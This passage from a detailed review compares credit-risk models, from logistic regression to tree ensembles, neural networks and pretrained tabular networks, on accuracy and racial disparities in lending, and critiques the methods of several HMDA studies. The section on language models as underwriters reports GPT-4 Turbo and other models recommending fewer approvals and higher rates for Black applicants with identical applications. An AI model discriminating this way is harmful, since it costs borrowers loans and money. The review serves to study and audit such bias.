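A newer type of network, described in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), needs no training on the lender's own loans. Developers generate millions of artificial tables, each from a different random rule linking inputs to outcomes, and train one network to predict hidden outcomes in a table from the rows whose outcomes are visible. A lender then feeds in its past loans together with a new application, and the network estimates the applicant's risk in a single pass, without changing its weights. The estimate combines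 the lender's data with patterns that were common in the artificial tables. This helps when the lender has little data, but makes the estimate worse if real loans follow different patterns.

### Who gains and who loses

The additive model described earlier estimates a 7.8% default risk for applicants with both problems. If 50 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 150 of 1,000 in group B have both problems, a lender that breaks even at a 10% risk would approve all 200 using this model. With a tree ensemble that estimates their risk at 20%, the lender would deny them all, and the gap in denial rates between the groups would rise from zero to 10 percentage points. If the 20% estimate is correct, the lender would avoid 40 defaults but also deny loans to 160 people who would have repaid, 120 of them in group B.

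Much of this change comes from denying more people. Both models rank these applicants as the riskiest of the four types, so a lender that denied exactly 200 people would deny the same ones under either model. The ranking changes only if some other applicants have risk estimates between 7.8% and 20%. Suppose 200 people, 150 in group A and 50 in group B, have neither problem but recently missed a payment, and both models correctly estimate their risk at 12%.

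| Model, with 200 denials | Applicants it denies | Denial rate, A | Denial rate, B | Would-be defaulters denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Missed payment | 15% | 5% | 24 |
| Tree ensemble | Both problems | 5% | 15% | 40 |

The tree ensemble is more accurate and makes fewer wrongful denials overall (160 compared with 176), but most of its gains go to group A and most of its losses fall on group B.

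The opposite can also happen. The additive model fitted to all 10,000 loans estimated a 5.9% risk for applicants with a single problem, when their true risk was 4%. At a 5% threshold, that model wrongly rejects these applicants and a tree ensemble approves them, so the tree ensemble benefits whichever group has more of them.

Adding the interaction term makes the logistic regression match the tree ensemble in all these cases. A single missing term may therefore explain why two model families produce different group gaps.

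### Small groups and noisy inputs

Logistic regression uses the same weights for every borrower. If a high loan-to-value ratio raises default risk more for a group that makes up 5% of borrowers, the ratio's weight will mostly reflect the other 95%. A tree ensemble or a neural network can learn the group's different pattern through variables that correlate with membership in it, but only if the data contain enough of the group's loans. With too few, these more flexible models may fit noise in the group's loan history, while logistic regression at least gives the group a stable estimate.

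Noisy inputs raise a similar problem. In all three families, training gives a noisy input less influence. But an input can be noisier for some people than for others. Credit scores, for example, are noisier for people with few accounts, so a single weight on the score is too large for them and too small for everyone else. A tree can split on the number of accounts first and then rely less on the score for people with few accounts. In Blattner and Nelson's data, though, this flexibility barely narrowed the AUC gap between groups.

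### What limits lenders put on models

Lenders often impose monotonic constraints on a model. For example, they may require that the predicted risk never falls when the debt-to-income ratio rises and everything else stays the same. In a logistic regression without bins or interaction terms, the modeller only has to check the sign of one weight. In a tree ensemble, the algorithm rejects any split that breaks the rule. In a neural network, the modeller restricts the weights or adds a penalty during training. The constraint stops a model from favouring applicants with more debt because a handful of them happened to repay. It still allows the interaction in the example, because each problem raises the risk whether or not the other is present.

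A second limit is the duty to explain. US law entitles a denied applicant to the specific reasons for the decision, and Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, add that institutions and supervisors must be able to scrutinise a credit model's outputs. With an additive logistic regression, a lender can list the inputs that added most to the applicant's log-odds. When inputs interact, there is no single right way to divide their combined effect. Shapley values, a method that Baesens and colleagues describe as popular in the industry, average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the risk is 2% with neither a high debt-to-income ratio nor a high loan-to-value ratio, 4% with either one alone and 20% with both, each adds 2 percentage points when it comes first and 16 when it comes second, so each gets a share of 9 points.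 An applicant who learns that each problem added 9 points might not realise that fixing either one would remove 16.

### How much accuracy the flexible families add

To test whether real loans contain enough of these patterns to matter, researchers have run many methods on the same credit datasets. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) ranked 41 methods on eight consumer-loan datasets in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*. The average ranks over six performance measures, where lower is better, were 14.8 for random forest, 18.8 for a neural network, 19.3 for logistic regression and 21.0 for an early form of gradient boosting. Methods that combined models from several families took the first eleven places.

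Ranks don't show how large the differences between models are, so Lessmann and colleagues also estimated the cost of each model's mistakes. They averaged over scenarios in which approving a bad loan costs between 2 and 50 times as much as refusing a good one. Compared with logistic regression, random forest cut these costs by 5.7% and the neural network by 3.4%. The method ranked most accurate cut them by 4.8%, less than random forest did.

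By 2021, gradient boosting had overtaken the other methods. Gunnarsson and colleagues compared ten methods on ten datasets, and XGBoost, a newer version of boosting, ranked first. A network with one hidden layer came second, random forest third, and logistic regression tied for fourth with a three-layer network. Five-layer networks did worse. XGBoost's lead over logistic regression was modest, with a 58% probability that its AUC was better by more than 0.01 and a 40% probability that the two were within 0.01. Logistic regression fell well behind on 5,960 home-equity loans, possibly because it missed interactions or nonlinear effects. In *Predicting Consumer Default*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2021) reported that a deep-learning model consistently beat standard credit scoring models on the same data, but a standard score is easier to beat than XGBoost.

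The newest benchmark, by Baesens and colleagues, covers 33 methods and 14 default datasets. These are some of the average AUCs:

| Method | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | 0.715 |
| Random forest | Tree ensemble | 0.739 |
| XGBoost | Tree ensemble | 0.725 |
| CatBoost | Tree ensemble | 0.750 |
| Standard multilayer network | Neural network | 0.740 |
| T2G-Former | Neural network designed for tables | 0.749 |
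| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained neural network | 0.764 |

CatBoost, another form of gradient boosting, outperforms logistic regression by 0.035, and the best network trained from scratch matches CatBoost. Two boosting methods can differ more from each other than CatBoost differs from that network, so the results of a study that tests only one method per family may reflect the choice of method rather than the family.

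TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets and CatBoost on 13, though its average lead over CatBoost was only 0.015. Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee an advantage, since the original TabPFN, from 2023, scored 0.703, below logistic regression. However, its developers built it for tables of at most 1,000 rows, and most of these datasets are far larger.

The pretrained networks' advantage was larger when data were scarce. With samples of 750 loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. With 30,000 loans, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 to 0.009.

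TabPFN-3 ranks borrowers well but understates their risk. Its mean predicted default rate was too low on every dataset, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, whereas logistic regression's average error was close to zero. A lender would need to rescale TabPFN-3's estimates before applying a break-even threshold, or it would approve too many loans.

These averages may not hold for mortgages, because between 6.7% and 40% of the loans in each dataset defaulted, and mortgage defaults are usually much rarer. Baesens and colleagues tested the effect of rarer defaults by removing defaulted loans from six of the larger datasets. When 15% of loans defaulted, CatBoost scored 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. When 0.25% defaulted, logistic regression scored slightly higher than CatBoost, 0.689 against 0.683, and TabPFN-3 scored higher than both at 0.718. CatBoost ran without tuning in this test,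 which may have lowered its scores.

Logistic regression comes close to tree ensembles when a lender has only a few hundred loans or very few defaults. On larger datasets, a modeller may be able to bring it closer by adding hand-made bins and interaction terms. The benchmark's standard data preparation included neither, so adding them might close part of the 0.035 gap between logistic regression and CatBoost.

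## Comparisons of models trained on past approval decisions

The credit benchmarks compare model families on accuracy but not on how they treat different groups. HMDA data include applicants' race, so several research teams have used them to measure both. Their models are trained on lenders' past decisions, so accuracy here means agreement with those decisions.

By that standard, tree ensembles and neural networks beat logistic regression, by 0.05 to 0.06 AUC in the largest comparison. The evidence is mixed on whether they also treat groups less equally. In two studies, random forest had larger racial gaps than logistic regression on most measures, but researchers in two others ranked it as the fairer model. Much of this disagreement seems to come from differences in how the studies handled thresholds, class weights and labels.

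### A lender with $1 billion

Lee and Floridi trained their five methods on 50,000 approved and 50,000 denied applications from 2011, leaving out race, sex and the minority share of the neighbourhood's population. They imagined a single lender with $1 billion that ranks applicants by their predicted chance of repaying and lends from the top until the money runs out. They assumed that every loan past lenders granted would be repaid in full and every loan they denied would have returned nothing.

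The study plotted each model by the share of Black applicants it denied and by "financial inclusion", defined as the value of the loans multiplied by the model's accuracy. For $1 billion in loans, a model that is right 60% of the time scores $600 million, equal to 4,000 loans of the median size. Moving from naive Bayes to random forest added $55.27 million, or 368 loans, and lowered the share of Black applicants denied. Moving from logistic regression to a single decision tree added $15.6 million but raised that share.

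Since the lender always has $1 billion, these sums are accuracy differences of 5.5 and 1.6 points expressed in dollars. They don't show how many people get a loan, because two models that each agree with past lenders on 70% of the 100,000 applications can approve different numbers of them.

| | Cautious model | Generous model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants it approves | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Of these, approved by past lenders | 30,000 | 40,000 |
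| Applicants it denies | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Of these, denied by past lenders | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| "Financial inclusion" | $700 million | $700 million |

The generous model approves 50% more people than the cautious model and gets the same score. The score also doesn't reflect how much money the lender would make. If past lenders' decisions were always right, 75% of the cautious model's borrowers would repay, compared with 67% of the generous model's. The score also depends on the mix of applications. Approving everyone would score $500 million on the balanced sample and $756 million on the full 2011 data, where lenders approved 75.6% of applications.

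The chart is therefore best read as a plot of accuracy against denials of Black applicants. It doesn't include the denial rate for white applicants, so random forest may simply deny more people of every race than logistic regression does.

A second set of results does compare the two groups. Random forest had larger racial gaps than logistic regression on every error measure except predictive parity, where logistic regression's gap was 30 points larger. Chouldechova's equation makes such a conflict likely. Lenders had denied 71% of Black applicants and 48% of white applicants in the sample, and when the rates differ that much, a model that does well on one measure tends to do badly on another. Fuster and co-authors, who studied repayment, also found larger disparities with random forest.

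### The same test on 2021 applications

Samad and colleagues, most of whom work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil-rights organisation, repeated the exercise on applications from 2021. They again used the five methods, a balanced sample and an imaginary lender. Random forest was again the most accurate, with a median accuracy just above 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. When race was not an input, the random forest also had a high denial rate for Black applicants.

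They also published gaps between white and Black applicants, in percentage points:

| Measure | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Share denied, among applicants whom lenders denied | 6 | 24 |
| Share denied, among applicants whom lenders approved (wrongful-denial rate) | 10 | 43 |
| Predictive parity | 18 | 3 |

The 43-point gap favors white applicants, who had the lower false positive rate. Samad and colleagues defined denial as the positive outcome, so a false positive is someone whom lenders approved and the model denies. They nevertheless read the lower rate as a disadvantage for white applicants, which would be correct only if a false positive were someone whom lenders denied and the model approves.

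The denial rates support the first interpretation. Samad and colleagues remark that random forest seems to disadvantage white applicants on this measure while denying many Black applicants. A reversed sign would explain this more simply than their conclusion that fairness metrics can obscure what happens to borrowers. If random forest denied 20% of the white applicants lenders had approved, it would deny 63% of the Black applicants lenders had approved.

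The size of these gaps is less certain than their direction. The paper defines its equalized-odds figure as the average of the two error-rate gaps, which would be 8 for logistic regression and 33.5 for random forest, but it reports 6 and 24. These are the same numbers as in the first row above, so at least one column contains a mistake. The "approved" applications also include mortgages that institutions bought from other lenders without deciding on an application.

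When the paper treats people of colour as a single group, the wrongful-denial gap is 21 points for random forest and zero for logistic regression. A lender that tested only the combined group would miss the 10-point gap that its logistic regression has for Black applicants.

Samad and colleagues propose what they call a horizontal search, in which lenders use such comparisons to look for less discriminatory alternatives. A lender trains several model families on the same data, plots accuracy against minority denials, picks the model that best fits its priorities and records why. In most earlier proposals, the lender varies the settings of a single model family. A horizontal search needs little computing power, so small lenders could afford it.

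The weakness is that a model's position on the plot depends on its threshold and settings as well as its family. A lender that tries one threshold per family might reject random forest because of a gap that a different threshold would shrink. The paper also describes the single tree and nearest neighbours as a middle ground between accuracy and fairness, but that result comes from models that used race as an input, which US law forbids.

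### Adding race as an input

Both teams retrained their models with race included, and they came to opposite conclusions about Black denials.

In Lee and Floridi's data, accuracy hardly changed. Random forest and the single tree gained a little and naive Bayes lost a little, while the changes for logistic regression and nearest neighbours were too small to distinguish from chance. Denial rates for Black applicants tended to rise, but these increases were much smaller than the differences between models.

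Lee and Floridi suggest that including race adds little accuracy because models can already infer it from the other inputs. To check, they trained each method to predict race instead of the loan decision. Random forest, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes did this better than logistic regression and the single tree. That supports the idea that the other inputs carry racial information, but it doesn't explain the accuracy results. If race added little because models could infer it, random forest should have gained less from it than logistic regression did, but it gained more.

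Samad and colleagues found that models with race as an input often denied fewer Black applicants. A later poster by Samad and colleagues omits the "often" and presents the finding as evidence that race-aware models can help minority borrowers.

The rise that Lee and Floridi found is what one would normally expect from a decision label. When logistic regression has a yes-or-no input for being Black, the weights that minimise the log loss satisfy

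$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{Black}} p_i = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{Black}} y_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated chance of denial and $y_i$ is 1 if the lender denied the application. The average estimate for Black applicants must therefore equal the rate at which lenders denied them, 71% in the 2011 sample. Without the race input, the model can only reach that average through proxies. Because proxies reveal race imperfectly, the estimate will usually fall short of 71%, and adding race will raise it.

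Adding race can lower Black denials if the model without race overstates Black applicants' risk, or if many Black applicants are close to the threshold. A random forest doesn't have to satisfy the equation, so the 2021 result is possible. But expecting the same result elsewhere would be unwise, because a model trained on lenders' decisions with race as an input can copy any extra strictness they applied to Black applicants.

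### Three families on New York applications

Atif and Giudici's comparison is the only one here that includes all three model families and measures gaps between groups for each. They used 446,902 applications from New York State in 2017, of which lenders declined 18.4%. The 13 inputs included income, loan amount, loan purpose, the applicant's sex and the neighbourhood's minority population, but not the applicant's race, credit score or debt-to-income ratio.

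The study reported the difference between the two racial groups' predicted denial rates and the ratio between them. These two figures determine both rates. If the difference is $D$ and the ratio is $R$, the majority group's denial rate is $D/(R-1)$. For gradient boosting, this is 7.06 / 1.786, or about 4%.

| | AUC | Denial rate, majority | Denial rate, minority | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
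| Logistic regression | 0.679 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5 |
| Random forest | 0.735 | 30.2% | 50.9% | 20.7 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.736 | 4.0% | 11.0% | 7.1 |
| Neural network | 0.730 | 2.7% | 6.6% | 3.9 |
| Actual lenders | – | 17.0% | 31.3% | 14.3 |

(The lenders' rates follow from another of the study's figures. When the researchers made the two groups equal in size, the overall denial rate rose from 18.4% to 24.2%.)

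A lender could not choose between logistic regression and random forest from the last column alone, where logistic regression appears almost 14 times as fair, because the two models deny very different shares of applicants. Logistic regression denies only 0.3%, fewer than 400 of the 134,000 applicants in the test data, while random forest denies 32%.

The three more flexible models look much more alike when compared by odds. The odds of denial for minority applicants are 2.4 times those for majority applicants under random forest, 2.6 times under the neural network and 3.0 times under gradient boosting, compared with 2.2 times under the actual lenders. Odds ratios also change with the threshold, so they can't replace a comparison at equal denial rates. But they suggest that most of the difference between gaps of 20.7 and 3.9 points comes from how many people each model denies.

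Random forest probably denies so many applicants because of its class weights. Atif and Giudici say it used balanced weights, which make each denial count 4.4 times as much as each approval during training. They say logistic regression had no such weights and mention none for the other two models. Balanced weights inflate the predicted risks as balanced training data do, so a threshold of 0.5 denies everyone whose risk is above average.

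### A fairness test based on prediction errors

Denial-rate gaps depend on the threshold, so Atif and Giudici propose a measure that doesn't use one. An application's error is the distance between the actual outcome and the model's estimated chance of denial. If a lender denied an application to which the model gave a 30% chance of denial, the error is 0.7. The researchers sort all the errors from smallest to largest and plot how each group's errors accumulate along that ranking. The test statistic increases with the gap between the two curves, after allowing for the groups' sizes.

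To see whether chance could produce such a difference, they shuffled the race labels 2,000 times and recalculated the statistic each time. For all four models, no shuffle matched the real value, so they rejected the hypothesis that each model was fair. Random forest had the smallest statistic, 19, compared with 70 to 79 for the others. This is one of the main reasons they concluded that tree-based models offer the best combination of accuracy and fairness.

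Class weights could also explain that result. A model that ignores the application and gives everyone the same estimated chance of denial can't favour either group, yet it would fail the fairness test without class weights and pass it with balanced ones. Without weights, the estimate is 18.4%, so the error is 0.18 for each applicant whom a lender approved and 0.82 for each one whom a lender denied. Lenders denied minority applicants more often, so the average error is 0.38 for the minority and 0.29 for the majority. With balanced weights, the estimate is 50%, and the average error is 0.5 in both groups.

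A second analysis complicates this explanation. The researchers used equal numbers from each group and tuned every model again. They don't mention class weights among random forest's new settings, yet its statistic was still the lowest, at 28 compared with 65 to 71 for the others. If the forest had no weights, something else must have lowered its statistic. It seems more likely that the weights were still used, because gradient boosting had almost the same AUC and a statistic more than twice as large. Training all four models with the same weights would show whether the weights explain the difference.

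As the constant-estimate example shows, without class weights even a model that treats everyone identically fails the test when lenders denied one group more often. The four rejections are therefore better evidence about the lenders' decisions than about the models. Atif and Giudici similarly attribute the disparity to the data and not to any one algorithm.

They also convert the curves into a fairness score between 0 and 1, which is less reliable than the test. In a simulation where 10% of applicants belonged to a minority, they deliberately made the model's predictions for that minority worse, yet logistic regression's fairness score rose from 0.59 to 0.72. They attribute this to the unequal group sizes and advise caution, since the minority makes up only 9.4% of the New York data. When they made the real groups equal in size, random forest fell from first place on this score to last, and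 gradient boosting moved into first.

This affects their search for the inputs behind the disparity. They retrained each model several times, leaving out a different input each time, and found that removing loan purpose improved the fairness score most. However, removing it also worsened the test statistic for all four models (from 19 to 41 for random forest) and reduced the AUC by 0.05 to 0.08.

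Removing the neighbourhood's minority population from the models' inputs looks more promising. The test statistic fell from 79 to 64 for logistic regression, from 19 to 13 for random forest and from 73 to 68 for gradient boosting, but rose slightly for the neural network. The AUC changed by less than 0.003 for every model. A lender could apparently drop this proxy with almost no loss of accuracy, although most of the disparity would remain.

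### How much a model relies on race

Another way to compare models is to include race as an input and measure how much it influences the estimates. *Countering racial discrimination in algorithmic lending* (Agarwal, Muckley and Neelakantan, 2023) did this with 157,269 New York applications from 2017 and seven yes-or-no inputs. It used Shapley values, which divide each estimate among the inputs. Race accounted for about 33% of the inputs' total influence in logistic regression and 4% in random forest. Random forest was also at least as accurate, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67 compared with 0.63 to 0.64, so the paper called it the ethically preferable model.

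Agarwal and colleagues used data from two HMDA categories, loans that lenders granted and applications that lenders approved but applicants did not accept. They wrongly labeled the second category as loans that the lender declined, and left out a third category, which contains the actual denials. The models therefore seem to predict who turns down a mortgage, and we can learn little from them about who gets one.

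Their way of adding up Shapley values is also doubtful. They sum each input's signed contributions over all applicants, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose race adds 9 points of risk for each of 10 Black applicants and subtracts 1 point for each of 90 white applicants. Race changes every estimate, but the sum is zero. The totals also depend heavily on how the researchers balanced the sample. The 33% comes from a sample they balanced by discarding granted loans. When they used a mixture of discarding and duplicating instead, the same calculation gave 17%, even though the weight on race in the logistic regression rose from 0.36 to 0.45.

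Even a sound measure of how much a model relies on race wouldn't show how large the gap in denial rates between groups is. A random forest can rely less on the race input when other inputs act as proxies for race, and it may still deny just as many Black applicants.

Averages can also hide what happens to particular kinds of loan. Atif and Giudici describe a 2025 study by Babaei, Giudici and Neelakantan in which random forest seemed fair overall but, like logistic regression, was unfair for large loans. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, where a pattern within subgroups disappears or reverses in the total. Giudici and Neelakantan (2022) had earlier proposed checking for it by comparing applicants at the same level of a variable that is correlated with race. Invented numbers show how it can happen:

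| | Small loans | Large loans | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials, Black applicants | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
| Denials, white applicants | 40 of 400 (10%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

The overall denial rates are equal, but a Black applicant for a large loan is twice as likely to be turned down. So the two studies may not contradict each other about random forest overall. Babaei and colleagues' result shows the risk of approving a model on its overall figures alone.

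### A deep network with inputs from after the decision

In Atif and Giudici's comparison, the neural network came slightly behind both tree ensembles. Hodges, Connell and colleagues found the opposite in *Deep Learning, Feature Selection and Model Bias with Home Mortgage Loan Classification*, which used 110,000 HMDA records from 2007 to 2017. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A five-layer network scored about 89%, random forest 84.6% and XGBoost 84%.

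These scores are probably too high for every model. The inputs included the rate spread, which measures how far the loan's interest rate exceeds a benchmark, and the type of institution that later bought the loan. Only a loan that was granted can have a buyer, so the buyer type reveals the outcome of many applications, and a lender wouldn't have it when deciding on a new one.

The scoring also favored the network. Hodges and colleagues trained it once and reported its best result on the same data they used to decide when to stop training, while they averaged the other models' results over ten random splits of the data. They also counted approved applications as denied when the applicant didn't accept the offer. They included race and sex as inputs and warned that the models used them, but they didn't measure how denials differed between groups.

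### Language models as underwriters

A lender can use a general-purpose language model to decide on applications without training it on any loans. The model's criteria for a good applicant then come from the text it was trained on. Researchers usually test such models for disparate treatment by submitting the same application twice and changing only the applicant's race. The result isn't comparable with a gap in denial rates between racial groups, which also reflects real differences in applicants' finances.

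Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 HMDA data. They made six versions of each by combining two races with three invented credit scores, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical applications, and suggested an interest rate 0.35 points higher.

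The approval gap was larger for weaker applications, growing to 13.3 percentage points at a credit score of 654. A Black borrower with that score and an average loan of $334,000 would pay about $35,700 more interest over 30 years. Bowen and colleagues also give two quite different estimates of how much higher a Black applicant's credit score would need to be for an equal chance of approval: 52 points in the introduction and about 120 in the results.

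Disparities remained when the application left out race but included a name that people associate with Black or white Americans, or a city with a large or small Black population. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns, and the newer ones were not consistently better.

Changing the instructions helped more. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell by 60%. This is far easier than retraining a model but hard to rely on, since nobody can predict how another model will respond, or how the same model will respond to a differently worded application.

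Bowen and colleagues then checked the recommendations against real loans with known credit scores. Without information about race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested interest rates that correlated strongly with those of real lenders. Its suggested rates also helped predict which borrowers would fall behind on payments, even after the researchers accounted for the lenders' pricing. Black and white borrowers fell behind at similar rates, so the higher interest rates the model suggested once it had the borrower's race didn't correspond to higher risk in the data.

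*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) compared a short request with a longer one that added facts such as income, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio. Racial differences in the suggested interest rates were generally smaller and less frequent with the longer request, but for four of the five models they were still larger than the gap an earlier study found among real borrowers with similar finances.

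*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested models on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically white name. The paper reports that the models' decisions were fair but their internal workings still contained racial bias. An audit that looks only at decisions would miss this bias, which might surface in some other task.

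*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a loan officer's work, using synthetic files designed to cover unusual cases. The best commercial model reached an F1 score of only 80.8%, and the models tended to treat applicants with non-English names as foreign. Adjusting for the model's confidence raised the best score to 83.6% and reduced this bias.

The result of a fairness audit can depend on how the computer rounds numbers. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) audits a logistic regression, a neural network and a small language model on HMDA data, running each in several number formats, some of which save computing time by rounding more heavily. In some cases, changing the format alone made a model fail a fairness test it had passed, or pass one it had failed.

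Under HMDA's group definitions, every such change involved "joint" applications, where the two applicants differ in sex, race or ethnicity. In a comparison of only men and women, the language model's equalized-odds gap was 2.8 percentage points in the most precise format and 2.0 in a much coarser one, and it passed in both. A lender whose model is close to the pass mark should therefore test it in the format the lender will use.

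### The comparisons side by side

The studies below measure gaps in different ways, and their models deny different shares of applicants, so the gaps can't be compared directly across studies.

| Study | Data and label | Inputs | Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Floridi | US, 2011, half denied; lender's decision | No race or sex | Logistic regression | 1.6 points below a single tree | Black denial rate 3.8 points below a single tree's |
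| | | | Random forest | 5.5 points above naive Bayes | Black denial rate 10.7 points below naive Bayes's |
| Samad and colleagues | US, 2021, half denied; lender's decision | No race or sex in the main accuracy test | Logistic regression | Below random forest | 10 points in wrongful-denial rate |
| | | | Random forest | Median above 67% | 43 points in wrongful-denial rate |
| Atif and Giudici | New York, 2017, 18% denied; lender's decision | No race; sex and neighbourhood minority population included | Logistic regression | AUC 0.679 | 1.5 points in denial rate, with 0.3% denied |
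| | | | Random forest | AUC 0.735 | 20.7 points, with 32% denied |
| | | | Gradient boosting | AUC 0.736 | 7.1 points, with 5% denied |
| | | | Neural network | AUC 0.730 | 3.9 points, with 3% denied |
| Agarwal and colleagues | New York, 2017; apparently whether the applicant accepted the offer | Race and six others | Logistic regression | AUC 0.63–0.64 | Not measured |
| | | | Random forest | AUC 0.63–0.67 | Not measured |
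| Hodges and colleagues | US, 2007–2017; lender's decision, with unaccepted offers as denials | Race, sex and facts from after the decision | Random forest | F1 84.6% | Not measured |
| | | | Gradient boosting | F1 84% | Not measured |
| | | | Neural network | F1 about 89% | Not measured |
| Bowen and colleagues | US, 2022, 1,000 applications; no training label | Race and an invented credit score | GPT-4 Turbo | Not measured for approvals | 8.5 points in approval rate between identical applications |

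## Comparisons of models trained on repayment

A model trained to match past lenders' decisions may reproduce their mistakes. For models trained on repayment instead, higher accuracy means better prediction of default. Tree ensembles are also more accurate by this standard, though on US mortgages their lead over a carefully built logistic regression is small. Their effect on racial disparities depends on which gap is measured. In simulations from the most detailed mortgage study, a random forest slightly narrowed the gap in approvals between Black and white borrowers but widened the gap in interest rates.

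### Who gains from a more flexible model

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) linked HMDA data to loan servicers' records to get the race, finances and payment history of borrowers for 9.4 million mortgages granted between 2009 and 2013. It counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years, and about 0.7% of the loans met that definition.

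The main logistic regression in Fuster and colleagues' 2020 slides was a stronger baseline than most comparisons use, because it put income, credit score and loan-to-value ratio into narrow bins and so could fit curved relationships. They trained it and a random forest on 70% of the loans and tested both on the rest. The random forest raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains, by 14.3%, though from a base of under 3%. It also raised a precision score, which reflects how many predicted defaults are real, by 5.1%.

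The AUC rose from 0.857 for the logistic regression with bins to 0.863 for the random forest. The random forest would correctly order six or seven more of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. A logistic regression without bins scored 0.852, so the bins accounted for about two-fifths of the total improvement. XGBoost gave results similar to the random forest's.

The researchers then compared each borrower's two risk estimates and called those whose estimate fell "winners". In Fuster and colleagues' summary of the study, about 65% of white and Asian borrowers were winners, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. These shares don't show how much anyone gained. Since the average estimate barely changed and well over half of all borrowers won, the losers' estimates must have risen by more, on average, than the winners' fell.

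### Why some borrowers must lose

Fuster and colleagues proved that a more flexible model always produces losers as well as winners, unless it changes nothing. Take two models that minimise the average squared error, where the second can fit everything the first can and more. Both have the same average estimate. The second model's estimate $q$ equals the first model's estimate $p$ plus a correction $u$ that averages zero and is uncorrelated with $p$, so

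$$\text{Var}(q) = \text{Var}(p) + \text{Var}(u).$$

The estimates spread out around an unchanged average, which means that some rise and others fall. Nothing in the proof mentions race. Groups fare differently if their members are spread differently across the inputs, as in this invented example with two groups of equal size:

| Credit score | Share of group A | Share of group B | True default risk | Straight-line estimate | Flexible estimate |
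|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 30% | 10% | 8.8% | 10% |
| Middle | 80% | 40% | 4% | 4.8% | 4% |
| High | 10% | 30% | 2% | 0.8% | 2% |

The straight-line model predicts an average default risk of 4.8% for both groups. The flexible model lowers the estimate for people with mid-range scores, who make up 80% of group A but only 40% of group B. Group A's average falls to 4.4% and group B's rises to 5.2%. The two groups have the same average score and race has no effect on default, so group B's predicted risk rises only because its scores vary more and the true relationship between score and default is curved.

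### Flexibility and triangulation

Fuster and colleagues describe two mechanisms. In the first, flexibility, the model learns the true shape of the relationship between the inputs and default. In the second, triangulation, the model infers race from combinations of permitted inputs.

Triangulation can also benefit people with middling scores, even though the score then matters only as a clue to race. In this example, the groups and scores are the same as in the table, but everyone in A has a default risk of 4% and everyone in B has a risk of 6%, whatever their score. A straight line fitted to the scores is flat and gives everyone 5%. A flexible model can fit the lower default rate among people with middling scores, two-thirds of whom belong to group A. It gives them 4.7% and everyone else 5.5%. Someone in group A with an excellent score gets a higher risk estimate than under the straight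 line because most people with excellent scores are in group B.

The random forest could triangulate, meaning that it could infer a borrower's race or ethnicity from other variables. When Fuster and colleagues trained each method to predict whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic, the random forest had an R² of 0.081, compared with 0.062 for the logistic regression with bins. Its AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.753 against 0.749.

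To measure how much triangulation (inferring race from other variables) contributed to default prediction, the researchers added race as an input to the logistic regression. If the random forest's advantage came mainly from inferring race, this should have closed the gap between the two models, but most of the gap remained. The researchers also made the changes in the reverse order, switching to the random forest first and then adding race.

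| Accuracy measure | Share of the gain from race, added first | Share from race, added last |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 8% | 10% |
| Precision score | 31% | 6% |
| R² | 8% | 7% |

The rest of the gain, between 69% and 94%, came from flexibility. The split depends on whether race or flexibility is added first, because race can partly stand in for a curve that a simple model has missed. In the first invented example, race has no effect of its own, but adding it to the straight-line model would give one-sixth of the flexible model's improvement, while adding it to the flexible model would give none. This may be why race accounts for 31% of the gain in precision when it is added first and only 6% when it is added last.

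These shares describe accuracy, which is a poor guide to what happens to a small group. If a model correctly raises the estimates for a share $s$ of borrowers by $\delta$ relative to everyone else's, the average squared error falls by $s(1-s)\delta^2$. For the same $\delta$, the improvement is less than a fifth as large when the group makes up 5% of borrowers as when it makes up half. So triangulation could account for little of the overall gain and still matter to Black borrowers. However, Fuster and colleagues also examined the interest rates the two models would produce, and there too they attributed the growing disparity mainly to flexibility.

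### Approvals and interest rates

To work out those rates, they simulated a market in which lenders compete until each loan just breaks even. For a loan of size $L$ at interest rate $R$, the condition is

$$(1-P)(1+R)L + P\tilde L = (1+\rho)L,$$

where $P$ is the chance of default, $\tilde L$ is what the lender recovers after a default and $\rho$ is its cost of funds. A riskier borrower pays a higher rate. But a higher rate also makes default more likely, so for some borrowers no rate breaks even, and the lender denies them.

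The effect of a higher interest rate on the risk of default is hard to estimate. Borrowers with high rates default more often partly because lenders charged more to people they already thought risky. Fuster and colleagues therefore used only fully documented loans backed by the government-sponsored mortgage companies, where lenders had less room to act on information missing from the records. They also scaled down their estimate of the effect of rates, because it was about 1.7 times the causal effect implied by earlier research.

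Fuster and colleagues' slides give the results. Rates are in percentage points above or below the market average.

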